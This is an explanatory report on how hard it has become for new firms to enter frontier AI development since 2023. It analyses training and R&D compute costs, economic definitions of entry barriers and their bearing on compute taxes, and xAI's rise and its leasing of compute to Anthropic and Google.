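# Entry into frontier AI development since 2023 and what it implies for barriers and taxes

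## What counts as entry into frontier AI, and why would a tax depend on it?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given date and the companies that make them. At the start of 2023 three companies led the field: OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Many others have since tried to join them, including Elon Musk's xAI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the French company Mistral and several startups whose founders left large laboratories. The cost of training a leading model has grown about 3.5-fold a year, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI that tracks computing power and model capabilities. Whether newcomers can still enter matters to investors, competition authorities and anyone who wants to tax AI. But people use "entry" for everything from a funding round to a model that rivals the best, so the term needs a definition.

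### What a newcomer has to build

A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing images or operating a computer, where older software did one. It is built on a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers make such a model. They first collect and clean a very large amount of data. In pre-training, the network works through billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months and produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but often responds poorly. Post-training refines it with further training on chosen examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and penalises bad ones. This stage needs less computing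 but a great deal of skilled labour. The company then builds a product around the model, as OpenAI built ChatGPT around its GPT models.

Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, an xAI model, took about 5×10²⁶ arithmetic operations. One Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform at most 1,979 trillion operations a second at low (8-bit) precision, the specification that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* uses as its standard. A single H100 running nonstop at that speed would need about 8,000 years to train Grok 4. Finishing in 100 days would take roughly 29,000 H100s, and more in practice, because no real run keeps every chip at its rated speed.

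Ordinary processors can't replace AI chips, which do enormous numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all AI chips. The H100 sold for $34,000 at its release in 2022, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, so 29,000 of them cost about a billion dollars, not counting buildings and electricity. Developers can rent instead, and OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Renting spreads the cost over time but doesn't increase the supply of chips, and leaders at most major AI companies have said they want more than they can get.

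### Who was already there

Two snapshots, from late 2022 and spring 2023, give much the same list of leaders. The first, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), ran 30 models from 12 organisations through the same tests. An OpenAI model was the most accurate, followed by one from Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia. An Anthropic model less than a tenth the size of the Microsoft-Nvidia model came third. The comparison did not include Google's PaLM or Gopher, from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, though the researchers expected both to be quite accurate.

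On 4 May 2023, the White House (2023) hosted the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google, four companies it placed "at the forefront of AI innovation". Microsoft was there largely because of its partnership with OpenAI, whose models it sold. The main incumbents, meaning companies already building leading models at the start of 2023, were therefore OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

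Meta is hard to classify. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was not invited to the meeting, which an official said was for companies "currently leading in the space" (Fortune, 2023). Meta had released a large open model, OPT, in 2022, but Liang and colleagues found that open models of that kind were consistently less accurate than the best closed ones. One could fairly call Meta a later entrant, but its progress would still be weak evidence of a new firm's chances, since Meta could pay for its models from its advertising business.

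### Four stages of entry

An entrant, then, is a company or unit that began building its own general-purpose models in 2023 or later, or whose first competitive model dates from then. It can pass through four stages:

1. It has funding to build a model.
2. It has released a model that it trained from scratch. Adapting an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, does not count.
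3. Its best model is within about six months of the best public model, meaning that it matches what the best public model could do about six months earlier.
4. It is still that close a year later.

The six-month limit is this report's own working rule. A limit of three or twelve months would also be defensible, and would give a shorter or longer list of successful entrants. A limit in months is workable because capability has risen at a fairly steady pace. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so six months corresponds to about 7 points.

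The definition of the third stage includes the word "about" because real cases can fall right on the line. An October 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. Its gap may be smaller or larger in other domains.

The stages are far apart. Suppose a company called Quillon raises $1 billion in the autumn of 2026. It has reached the first stage, and newspapers will probably call it a rival to OpenAI. But Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure was almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At that rate, Quillon's $1 billion would last a little over nine days. Part of Anthropic's bill is for answering customers' requests, which Quillon does not yet have to do. If that part is half, as it roughly was at OpenAI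 in 2025, the money would last less than three weeks. In 2023, when Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in the whole year, $1 billion would have lasted more than two years.

Suppose that Quillon spends carefully, rents its chips and, ten months later, reaches the second stage by releasing a model as good as the original GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of March 2023. This is difficult engineering, but the model is years out of date. By October 2024, 14 companies had already passed that mark, according to *Neural Network Effects*, an article from the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET). Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that one Microsoft site could complete 23 training runs of GPT-4's size every month.

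To reach the third stage, Quillon would need models nearly as good as those of developers with far more computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives central estimates for five of these developers at the end of 2025, ranging from 615,000 H100-equivalents (the computing power of that many H100 chips) at SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, to 1.7 million at OpenAI. A clever team might catch up with much less, but it would have to keep improving, because a company that matched the leaders and then stopped would be about 14 index points behind a year later. A funding announcement is therefore enough to establish that Quillon has raised a billion dollars, but establishing that it competes with the leaders requires comparing its models with theirs every few months.

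### Two meanings of "barrier"

Economists have disagreed for seventy years about which obstacles facing a firm like Quillon count as "barriers to entry". McAfee and Mialon (2004), in *Barriers to Entry in Antitrust Analysis*, trace the disagreement to two definitions. In 1956, Joe Bain defined a barrier as an advantage that lets established sellers persistently keep prices above competitive levels without attracting new firms. In 1968, George Stigler defined it more narrowly, as a cost of producing that firms seeking to enter an industry must bear and firms already in it do not.

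A large training bill is a barrier under Bain's definition if it keeps rivals out while incumbents charge more than their costs. Stigler's definition depends on whether the incumbents faced the same bill. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all paid to train their models, and they pay again for each new generation. If a newcomer can buy the same computing on the same terms, the bill is not a barrier in Stigler's sense, however large it is.

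A small model in *Sunk Costs and Antitrust Barriers to Entry* (Schmalensee, 2004) quantifies the difference. Buyers want Q = 1 − P units at price P. Every firm must first spend an unrecoverable sum F, after which production costs nothing and firms compete by choosing how much to sell. An incumbent alone charges 1/2 and takes in 1/4. If N entrants join it, each firm takes in 1/(N+2)², so the entrants can make a profit only if F is below that figure. For a single entrant, the limit is 1/9, or about 0.111.

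If F is 0.12, no rival enters, and the incumbent keeps charging 1/2 and earns 0.13 after its own outlay. Bain would see a barrier here and Stigler would not, since the incumbent also spent 0.12. If F is 0.10, one rival enters and the price falls to 1/3. If F is 0.05, two enter and it falls to 1/4. The number of entrants depends on their own entry cost, and the difference between that and the incumbent's cost doesn't affect it. Schmalensee therefore prefers Bain's definition for antitrust work, where the practical issue is whether new firms would force prices down.

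The size of the training bill alone doesn't establish a barrier to entry under either definition. Bain's definition requires evidence that incumbents can hold prices above cost. There was little sign of this in late 2024, when INET cited observers who thought that the leading laboratories were barely covering their variable costs. Stigler's requires evidence that entrants face worse terms than incumbents. INET's account suggests that they do, because the early leaders had locked up scarce computing power, private data and skilled researchers. A newcomer who must pay extra for the same chips, or wait longer for them, bears a cost that the incumbents do not. So entrants may face a Stigler barrier when they train a model, even if the training bill itself isn't one.

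The choice of definition has decided court cases. McAfee and Mialon cite a suit against the telephone company AT&T in which an American court, ruling in 1984, treated the need for a large capital outlay as an important barrier. Two years later another court applied Stigler's definition to health insurance and found no barriers.

Carlton (2005) argues in *Barriers to Entry* that both definitions miss the more useful question of how fast entry lowers high prices. The long run may be too far off to matter. This point seems strong for AI. A two-year delay would hardly matter in cement, but it would leave a model developer four times as far behind as the six-month rule allows.

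### Sunk cost, and what a firm can get back

F in Schmalensee's model is a sunk cost, meaning spending that a firm cannot recover if it leaves the market. A large cost is not necessarily sunk. A company that buys chips and then gives up can sell them or rent them out. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it, and chips stay in wide use after that. The company cannot recover the money it spent on a failed training run or on the salaries of the people who designed it. It can recover part of the cost of a finished model by licensing it, though for less and less as better models appear.

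The distinction matters because sunk costs make waiting attractive. McAfee and Mialon explain that a firm unsure of the market can wait, learn more and enter later, but loses that option once it has spent the money. Sunk costs and uncertainty together can therefore delay entry even where incumbents once paid the same price.

Investment in frontier AI has arguably been less uncertain than the sums involved would suggest. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that scaling laws, which link more training compute to better models, have made returns predictable enough for big companies to justify investing billions. It also identifies lack of access to large amounts of compute as a main obstacle for new companies, and predicts that they will catch up quickly if further scaling of pre-training stops yielding worthwhile gains. On that argument, the barrier to entry depends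 partly on whether scaling keeps working, which no company controls.

### Where a tax comes in

A corrective tax makes a firm pay for the harm or risk that its activity imposes on others. The textbook rate equals the marginal external damage, which is the harm to outsiders from one more unit of the activity (Albrecht 2026, *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*). For AI, the usual proposal is a compute tax, levied on the purchase, rental or use of computing power. Albrecht objects that it would raise the cost of everything made with AI, that legislators could hardly define what to tax, and that the work could move abroad. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* adds that a tax heavy enough to slow AI shrinks its own revenue base.

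Another objection is that such a tax would protect incumbents by raising costs for companies with little or no revenue to cover them. Stigler's definition of a barrier would be little help in judging this objection. Carlton repeats Stigler's example of a government that sells exactly 100 licences to operate in an industry. Entry is restricted, but there is no barrier under Stigler's definition because every firm pays the same market price for its licence. A tax that every developer pays at the same rate wouldn't count as a barrier either, though it might still keep firms out.

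Whether a tax keeps out rivals depends on how high the cost of entry already is. In Schmalensee's model, a levy that adds 0.02 to the cost of entry still lets one rival in if entry cost 0.08 before. If entry cost 0.10, the levy keeps out the only rival that would have entered. If it cost 0.15, no rival would have entered even without the levy. How far a tax on AI would shelter OpenAI, Google and Anthropic therefore depends on how many firms would otherwise enter, and on what stops the rest.

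## How much more does it cost to compete than it did in 2023?

Published figures for the cost of entry are hard to compare. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman et al., 2024) gives two figures for GPT-4. One is $40 million, which covers electricity and the value the hardware lost during the training run, and the other is $800 million, the price of buying the hardware. Neither includes OpenAI's earlier experiments or the salaries of the people who ran them, which a newcomer also has to pay for.

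### What goes into the cost of a training run

A company that buys chips still has them when a run ends, so charging the whole purchase to one model would overstate what the model cost. Cottier and colleagues instead charged each run for the value its hardware lost while the run lasted, an approach called amortisation. Chips lose value because newer ones do more for the same money. The researchers assumed a rate of decline that leaves a chip worth about 72% of its price after a year. For each chip:

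cost of the run ≈ value at the start × (hours of training ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

If a chip's value declines at a continuously compounded rate of 32% a year, using a $34,000 H100 for 100 days adds about $3,000 to the cost of training a model. The owner still has to pay the full $34,000 upfront.

Chips made up 44% of the average bill for hardware and energy. The rest of the server accounted for 29%, and the networking that lets thousands of chips work together for 17%. The researchers estimated the cost of electricity by multiplying the chips' power draw by the hours of training and the price per kilowatt-hour, allowing for cooling and other losses in the building.

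Staff costs took more guesswork, so the researchers estimated them for only four models: GPT-3, GPT-4, Meta's OPT and Google's Gemini Ultra. They started from each paper's list of contributors, assumed for most models that a typical contributor gave about a fifth of their working time, and valued a full year's work at around $330,000 including equity. With the computing used for experiments included, staff made up 29–49% of the total cost, hardware 47–64% and energy 2–6%, so doubling the price of electricity would have raised the total by only a few per cent.

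A simpler method multiplies the chip-hours by a rental price. It produces costs about twice as high on average, because large developers usually own their chips or have private deals with cloud companies. The rental figure is arguably the better guide for a newcomer with neither.

Among 41 models that ranked in the top ten by training compute at release, the amortised training cost rose 2.4-fold a year from 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9), and the rental cost rose 2.5-fold. Starting from GPT-4's $40 million, the researchers projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected a billion-dollar training run in 2024.

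### Growth since that forecast

In Epoch AI's November 2026 figures, costs grow 3.5-fold a year, faster than the 2024 rate of 2.4-fold. Over three years, the newer rate compounds to a 43-fold increase and the older one to 14-fold. The two rates cover different periods and sets of models, so they don't prove that growth has accelerated, but anyone still planning on the older rate would probably budget far too little.

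Two other trends imply roughly the same 3.5. Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, has grown 5-fold a year since 2020. Since 2023, the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown 1.49-fold a year, after inflation. Dividing 5 by 1.49 gives about 3.4. Developers have used cheaper computing to train bigger models and have also spent more.

Chip performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips that followed the H100. A company that bought its hardware in early 2024 soon faced rivals who were getting about twice as much performance for their money. Any entrant that spends most of its capital on one large purchase takes this risk.

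Had the billion-dollar run arrived before 2027? One can make a rough check with a formula from Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*:

cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Denain and Wu assume that pre-training achieves 15–35% of a chip's rated speed, a share known as utilisation, and that a chip-hour costs $1.50 to $3.00. They use a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, the rating at 16-bit precision and half the 8-bit figure. At 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, Grok 4's 5×10²⁶ operations come to about 560 million chip-hours and $1.1 billion. The ends of the ranges give $0.6 billion and $2.8 billion. Rental prices overstate the cost to a developer that owns its chips, but the largest runs seem to have cost a billion dollars, or nearly that, by the time Grok 4 came out in July 2025.

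### Most of the computing goes on research

Developers spend much more on research compute than on the final training run, which produces the released model. Before that run, they use research compute to test ideas at small and medium scale, generate synthetic training data, and train models they never release.

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion in 2024 on computing for inference (answering users' requests) and about $5 billion on computing for research and development (R&D). Only about $500 million of that $5 billion went to final training runs. The largest was probably GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI thinks took between 40,000 and 100,000 H100 chips and between 90 and 165 days. A run with 65,000 chips for 120 days, near the middle of those ranges, would cost about $370 million at $2 per chip per hour.

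These totals are approximate. They come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter of the year. The documents also listed $1 billion of research compute as one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed a two-year period and so counted $2 billion. Even so, the final runs would make up most of the $5 billion only if they had cost several times the estimate.

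Two much smaller companies have a similar pattern. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai had to disclose their R&D computing costs when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared these costs with the estimated price of training the models that each company had released:

| Company | Period | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
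| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The computing behind a model costs between four and ten times as much as the final training run. Cottier and colleagues had assumed a multiple of 1.2 to 4 for earlier models. Part of the difference may arise because Cottier and colleagues applied their multiple to the amount of computing, while Denain and Wu measure spending. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer operations.

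Any quoted price for a model needs checking, because it may cover only the final training run, as the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model does. A tax on final runs alone would miss most of what developers spend on R&D computing.

If most of the money goes on finding out what works, a company that can copy the findings should be able to avoid much of that spending. Followers would then use a larger share of their R&D compute on final training runs than leaders do. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai doesn't. Without its Hailuo video models, MiniMax's estimated share falls to 12.2%, although this is a lower bound because Denain and Wu could not remove the research behind Hailuo from the total. They consider the evidence inconclusive, which seems right with only three companies.

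### The whole computing bill

Companies also need computing to serve their customers, and their total spending has grown about as fast as the cost of training. Anthropic's spending has risen about 4-fold a year and OpenAI's about 3-fold, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Anthropic's spending in the third quarter of 2026 amounts to almost $40 billion a year, about 90 times the $433 million it spent in 2023.

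Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill rose especially steeply within 2026. It was $8.945 billion for the first half of the year (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). The second quarter accounted for $5.6 billion (Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026), which leaves about $3.3 billion for the first. The third quarter's bill of $9.9 billion was about three times that.

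Part of that growth comes from higher prices rather than more computing. About $5.0 billion of the third quarter's bill was for capacity under short-term commitments (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Anthropic's share prospectus states that such capacity "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Even Anthropic, one of the three original leaders, pays this premium when it needs chips quickly, and a newcomer without long contracts would presumably pay it on all its capacity.

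Only part of Anthropic's computing bill is a cost of entry, since much of the increase presumably went on serving customers. The bill for the third quarter of 2026 was 58% of revenue and 382% higher than a year earlier, according to Caijing's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026). That implies a bill of about $2 billion in the third quarter of 2025, when revenue was $1.4 billion. Computing spending therefore fell from about $1.50 per dollar of revenue to 58 cents. The best available figure for Anthropic's R&D is from 2025, when it spent $4.1 billion on training models out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI.

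OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's total for 2024 was just under $7 billion.

The up-front cost of facilities has grown too. Training Gemini Ultra, which Google announced in December 2023, took about 35 megawatts, according to *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), Cottier and colleagues' summary of their paper. The largest AI data centres now approach a gigawatt, nearly 30 times as much, although a site that size can do much more than train one model.

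In Epoch AI's cost model, a typical one-gigawatt data centre owned by a large American cloud company would cost $38 billion to build and equip, almost 50 times the price of GPT-4's hardware, and another $0.9 billion a year to run. Electricity would be about $0.6 billion of the annual cost, given the model's price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour and its assumptions about how heavily the servers are used. For a different project, Epoch AI estimated a higher capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power.

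Spreading the construction cost over the life of the buildings and equipment, and adding a return for investors, brings the total to about $8.5 billion a year. The total depends heavily on how long the computers stay useful. It would be about $13 billion a year if they lasted three years and $7 billion if they lasted seven, a difference many times larger than the electricity bill. The model also sets sales tax at zero because most American states exempt data-centre equipment, so a tax on AI chips would apply to goods that are often exempt from the ordinary tax.

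### Matching an older model gets cheaper

All these figures describe the cost of leading, or of working on the same scale as the leaders. Reaching a fixed level of capability gets cheaper every year, because chips improve and because developers learn to train an equally good model with fewer operations, through better data, network designs and post-training. Researchers call this second cause algorithmic progress.

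GPT-5, released in August 2025, was better than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year, but Epoch AI found that it used less training compute. OpenAI had previously increased training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT, so GPT-5 was an exception, but it shows that a newer method can produce a better model with less compute.

How do these savings compare with the rising cost of the frontier? The following example estimates what it would cost in 2026 to match the best models of a year earlier. It rests on these assumptions:

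- The leader spends $50 billion a year on computing, as OpenAI plans to in 2026. Half of this is for R&D, roughly OpenAI's share in 2025, and a tenth of the R&D half pays for final runs, as in 2024. That makes $25 billion for R&D, including $2.5 billion for final runs.
- Last year's best models took one-fifth as many operations to train as this year's, in line with the 5-fold trend.
- The follower pays the same price per operation as the leader. Both buy at today's prices, so the improvement in chips doesn't affect the comparison.
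- Algorithmic progress cuts the operations needed for a given level of capability threefold a year, and the follower knows the new methods. The threefold rate is illustrative and not a measurement.
- Staff and the cost of serving customers are left out.

The follower's final runs then cost $2.5 billion ÷ 5 ÷ 3, or about $167 million. If they make up a tenth of its R&D compute, as at OpenAI, the R&D bill is $1.7 billion. If they make up 22.6%, as at MiniMax, it is $0.7 billion. Matching last year's leader would thus take 3–7% of what the leader spends on R&D compute today. The rate of algorithmic progress is the shakiest of these assumptions, and the result changes a good deal with it:

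| Yearly fall in operations needed | Final runs | R&D compute, if final runs are 10% of it | R&D compute, if final runs are 22.6% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $500 million | $5.0 billion | $2.2 billion |
| 2-fold | $250 million | $2.5 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 3-fold | $167 million | $1.7 billion | $0.7 billion |
| 5-fold | $100 million | $1.0 billion | $0.4 billion |

Real companies operate on budgets of this relative size. MiniMax spent about 3% as much as OpenAI on R&D compute, and Z.ai about 4%, over slightly different periods. These figures don't measure how close their models came to OpenAI's.

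Staying a fixed distance behind the frontier, however, gets more expensive at the same rate as leading does. If the trends continue, final runs that matched the best models of 2026 would cost a follower about $580 million in 2027, 3.5 times what it paid to be a year behind in 2026. Training an equivalent of the model it matched in 2026 would cost only about $37 million in 2027, because chips would be 1.49 times better value and methods three times more efficient, but the follower would then be two years behind.

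Offering a fixed level of capability is cheap but not worth much. In a review of its 2025 findings, Epoch AI judged that new frontier capabilities would probably be widely available in less than a year, through open models that run on a personal computer. It concluded that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage with a fixed level of capability. An entrant that matched last year's leader would soon be selling something customers could download for free.

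Being six months behind the leader costs much more than being a year behind. On the same assumptions, the follower gets only half a year of savings, so its costs are the leader's divided by about 3.9 instead of 15. Its final runs cost about $650 million, and its R&D compute costs $6.5 billion, or $2.9 billion with MiniMax's proportions.

The example may also be too favorable to followers, since it is based on followers getting the leader's methods immediately. According to another Epoch AI analysis, copying is unlikely to make up for a tenfold gap in computing. Even a company that understood a rival's new method on release day would need perhaps three months for a training run, while the rival kept improving. In practice, it would first have to work out the method. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, may shorten that work. Denain and Wu note that Anthropic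 accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. Yet MiniMax still spent most of its R&D compute on something other than final training runs.

Quillon, the imaginary startup with $1 billion, could therefore afford the compute to match last year's leader only if algorithmic progress is fast or it can avoid much of the research. To come within six months of the leader, it would need at least $2.2 billion for R&D compute, excluding researchers' pay, even with the fastest progress in the table and MiniMax's proportions.

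## How did xAI reach the frontier, and why does it now rent computers to its rivals?

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 to catch up with OpenAI, and he had far more money than Quillon's billion dollars. Two years later xAI had one of the best models in the world. By late 2026 xAI belonged to Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, which was renting out chips to Anthropic and Google. At the time, Musk was telling employees that their own models had fallen behind.

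### Two years to the frontier

xAI released Grok 1 in November 2023, Grok 2 in August 2024, Grok 3 in February 2025 and Grok 4 in July 2025. With Grok 4, if not earlier, it reached the third stage of entry. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked the model first on its Intelligence Index at release, narrowly ahead of OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Only 20 months had passed since Grok 1.

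SpaceX told investors in its *S-1/A*, a share prospectus from June 2026, that Grok had reached "frontier-level performance" in scientific reasoning within two years of its first release, faster than other leading developers reported. That claim rests on one benchmark, GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-written science questions. The speed is also less impressive than it sounds, because xAI started later and could read about, or hire people to reproduce, methods that OpenAI and Google had to work out.

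The accounts that SpaceX published in May 2026 combine its figures with xAI's back to 2023, so it is hard to tell how much xAI itself raised. Together the two companies raised $13.1 billion by selling shares in 2024 and $18.8 billion in 2025, when they also borrowed $16.1 billion. Two $6 billion funding rounds that xAI announced in 2024 account for most of that year's total.

Much of the money went into Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. xAI brought the first cluster of chips online in 122 days, inside the shell of an existing factory. SpaceX compares this with an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100-megawatt data centre on an empty site. The comparison slightly favours xAI, because it started with a building, but saving even a year is a big advantage in a field that moves this fast. The first cluster of a second complex, Colossus II, took 91 days.

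The rated power of xAI's computers rose from 0.3 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 0.8 a year later and 1.0 in March 2026. By the middle of 2026 it was 1.4, according to the broker XTB. Few startups could have paid for such growth, and xAI didn't pay for it out of its own sales.

### What the accounts show

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 for $250 billion in stock. In *What SpaceX's Cursor Deal Says About xAI*, Peers found that price hard to reconcile with xAI's weakness in coding. SpaceX now reports an AI segment, which had an operating loss of $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025.

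Even that revenue overstates xAI's AI sales, because the segment includes the social network X. *Financial Review* (2026), an unofficial summary whose totals match SpaceX's, attributes $1.84 billion of the 2025 revenue to advertising and only $1.36 billion to AI products and infrastructure. The 2023 and 2024 revenue figures in the table below come from the same summary. The second-quarter 2026 figures come from XTB and SiliconANGLE (2026), and the third-quarter figures come from EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026).

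| Period | AI segment revenue | AI capital spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $3.0 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 2024 | $2.6 billion | $5.6 billion |
| 2025 | $3.2 billion | $12.7 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | $0.8 billion | $7.7 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $2.6 billion | $15.8 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $7.6 billion | $16.4 billion |

In the first nine months of 2026, SpaceX put about $40 billion into AI facilities and equipment, more than twice its total for the previous three years. Its satellite internet business, Starlink, could not have covered this, because the segment that contains it made an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025, less than the AI segment lost. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026 and expected to receive about $74 billion.

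The AI segment had an operating loss of $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $1.26 billion in the second, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* (2026). The segment's revenue then almost tripled. Cursor, a coding startup that SpaceX had just bought, and computing leases both contributed to the increase. In the third quarter, AI brought in more than Starlink, and SpaceX as a whole made its first operating profit as a public company (Gerut, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, 2026).

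### The leases to Anthropic and Google

The first lease became public on 6 May 2026. Anthropic took all of Colossus 1, the original Memphis site, with more than 220,000 Nvidia processors and 300 megawatts of power, according to Reuters (Dastin and Soni). SpaceX's June prospectus gives a larger figure of about 325,000 chips across Colossus and Colossus II. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June 2026. After the first three months, either company could end the agreements on 90 days' notice.

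The companies then enlarged the deal. Anthropic's prospectus lists agreements worth up to $120.5 billion that they signed and amended between May and October, according to *马斯克承认AI研发落后对手* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which should happen in December 2026.

Either side can still leave on 90 days' notice. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings and finds that the earliest date for giving notice moved from about August 2026 to January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other. Anthropic could therefore leave the first by early April and the second by the end of May. Its rent from December until those dates would total between $12 billion and $19 billion, depending on how the $3.1 billion divides between the two agreements.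 The rest of the $120.5 billion depends on both companies choosing to continue.

Google's smaller lease covers about 110,000 Nvidia chips for $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, or roughly $30 billion in all, and Google described it as bridge capacity while demand for its Gemini Enterprise product surged, according to The Next Web. Cape Fear Advisors noted in *SpaceX, Adding It Up* that SpaceX had to deliver the chips by 30 September to earn the first payment, and that Google could withdraw or take fewer before then. After 31 December 2026, either side can end the lease with 90 days' notice. The New York Times later put Google's payment at roughly $800 million a month, according to *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Faisal, 2026). Google may have taken fewer chips, or the newspaper's figure may be imprecise.

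At 730 hours a month, Anthropic's June terms come to $5.27 per chip-hour and Google's to $11.46, well above the $1.50 to $3.00 that Denain and Wu assumed for training runs. The comparison is rough, because the leases include other processors, storage and networking, and the chips may be newer and faster than the ones Denain and Wu had in mind. Still, the prices fit Anthropic's statement that it pays significantly more for capacity on short commitments.

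### What Musk told his staff

On 23 November 2026 The New York Times reported that Musk had told employees they were behind Anthropic, OpenAI and other competitors. According to IT之家's account of the article, Musk concluded that SpaceX would earn more by renting computing power to those competitors than by keeping all of it for its own products.

The newspaper had seen internal messages and talked to people who knew the business. In a group chat with hundreds of AI engineers, Musk posted data showing that the company was behind. In August, he briefly renamed the chat "Sell compute because we can't compete". He warned that anyone who wasted chips while the company was losing might be fired, and called such waste a betrayal of the team. Some engineers had to report on their work every week to prove that they needed the expensive chips.

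According to Faisal, the Times also reported Musk's view that the money each chip earns matters more than benchmark scores. Musk said developers that couldn't cover the cost of their chips might go bankrupt or end up renting them out.

Before the article appeared, Musk had told Cursor's staff that the AI unit had fallen behind and that he wasn't used to losing, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*. He was speaking in a video meeting on the day in August when SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor.

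### Did xAI fail, or did it find a better use for its chips?

SpaceX's spending supports Musk's account of how far behind xAI's engineers are, even though wanting them to work harder gave him a reason to exaggerate. When SpaceX revealed in April that it might buy Cursor, Peers argued that the main reason to do so was that xAI couldn't catch up with the leaders in coding. By then SpaceX had promised Cursor $10 billion in fees if the purchase fell through, which is a lot to pay for an option to buy the company if xAI could build a comparable product itself.

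Sales were weak too, although about 117 million people a month were using Grok's AI features in March 2026. In May, Fortune (2026) quoted an analyst's estimate that Grok earned less than $1 billion a year, while Anthropic was on track for more than $40 billion.

xAI reached the frontier in 2025 but seems to have lost its place there since. That does not make it a failed entrant in the way that a company with no competitive model would be. Whether it passes the test of the fourth stage depends on how far behind it fell, which should be judged by model scores rather than Musk's remarks.

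Based on the available figures, renting out the chips looks like the better use of them. At full delivery, the leases to Anthropic and Google would bring in about $4 billion a month, so SpaceX would earn as much in eight days as the analyst thought Grok earned in a year. SpaceX also keeps the margin that other developers pay to cloud providers. According to Fortune, Amazon, Microsoft and Google charge AI laboratories a margin of more than 30% for computing.

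This comparison is imperfect because the decision depends on how much Grok would have gained from the *extra* chips, including any improvement in later models, and nobody outside SpaceX can estimate that. The timing also suggests a motive besides efficiency. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) pointed out that the May deal turned unused computing into revenue just before SpaceX offered its shares to the public.

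Saying that the chips have a better use at Anthropic is largely the same as saying that Grok failed to attract enough customers. A chip earns more at Anthropic because Anthropic has more paying customers than it can serve. If Grok had been as popular as Claude, SpaceX would have had no spare chips to offer.

### The trouble at Colossus 1

Another explanation is that SpaceX rented out Colossus 1 because it couldn't use the site properly. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) draws on a Bloomberg investigation to describe delays in sending data between Colossus 1 and two other campuses more than ten miles away. The site also had an ageing network and a mix of Nvidia chip generations.

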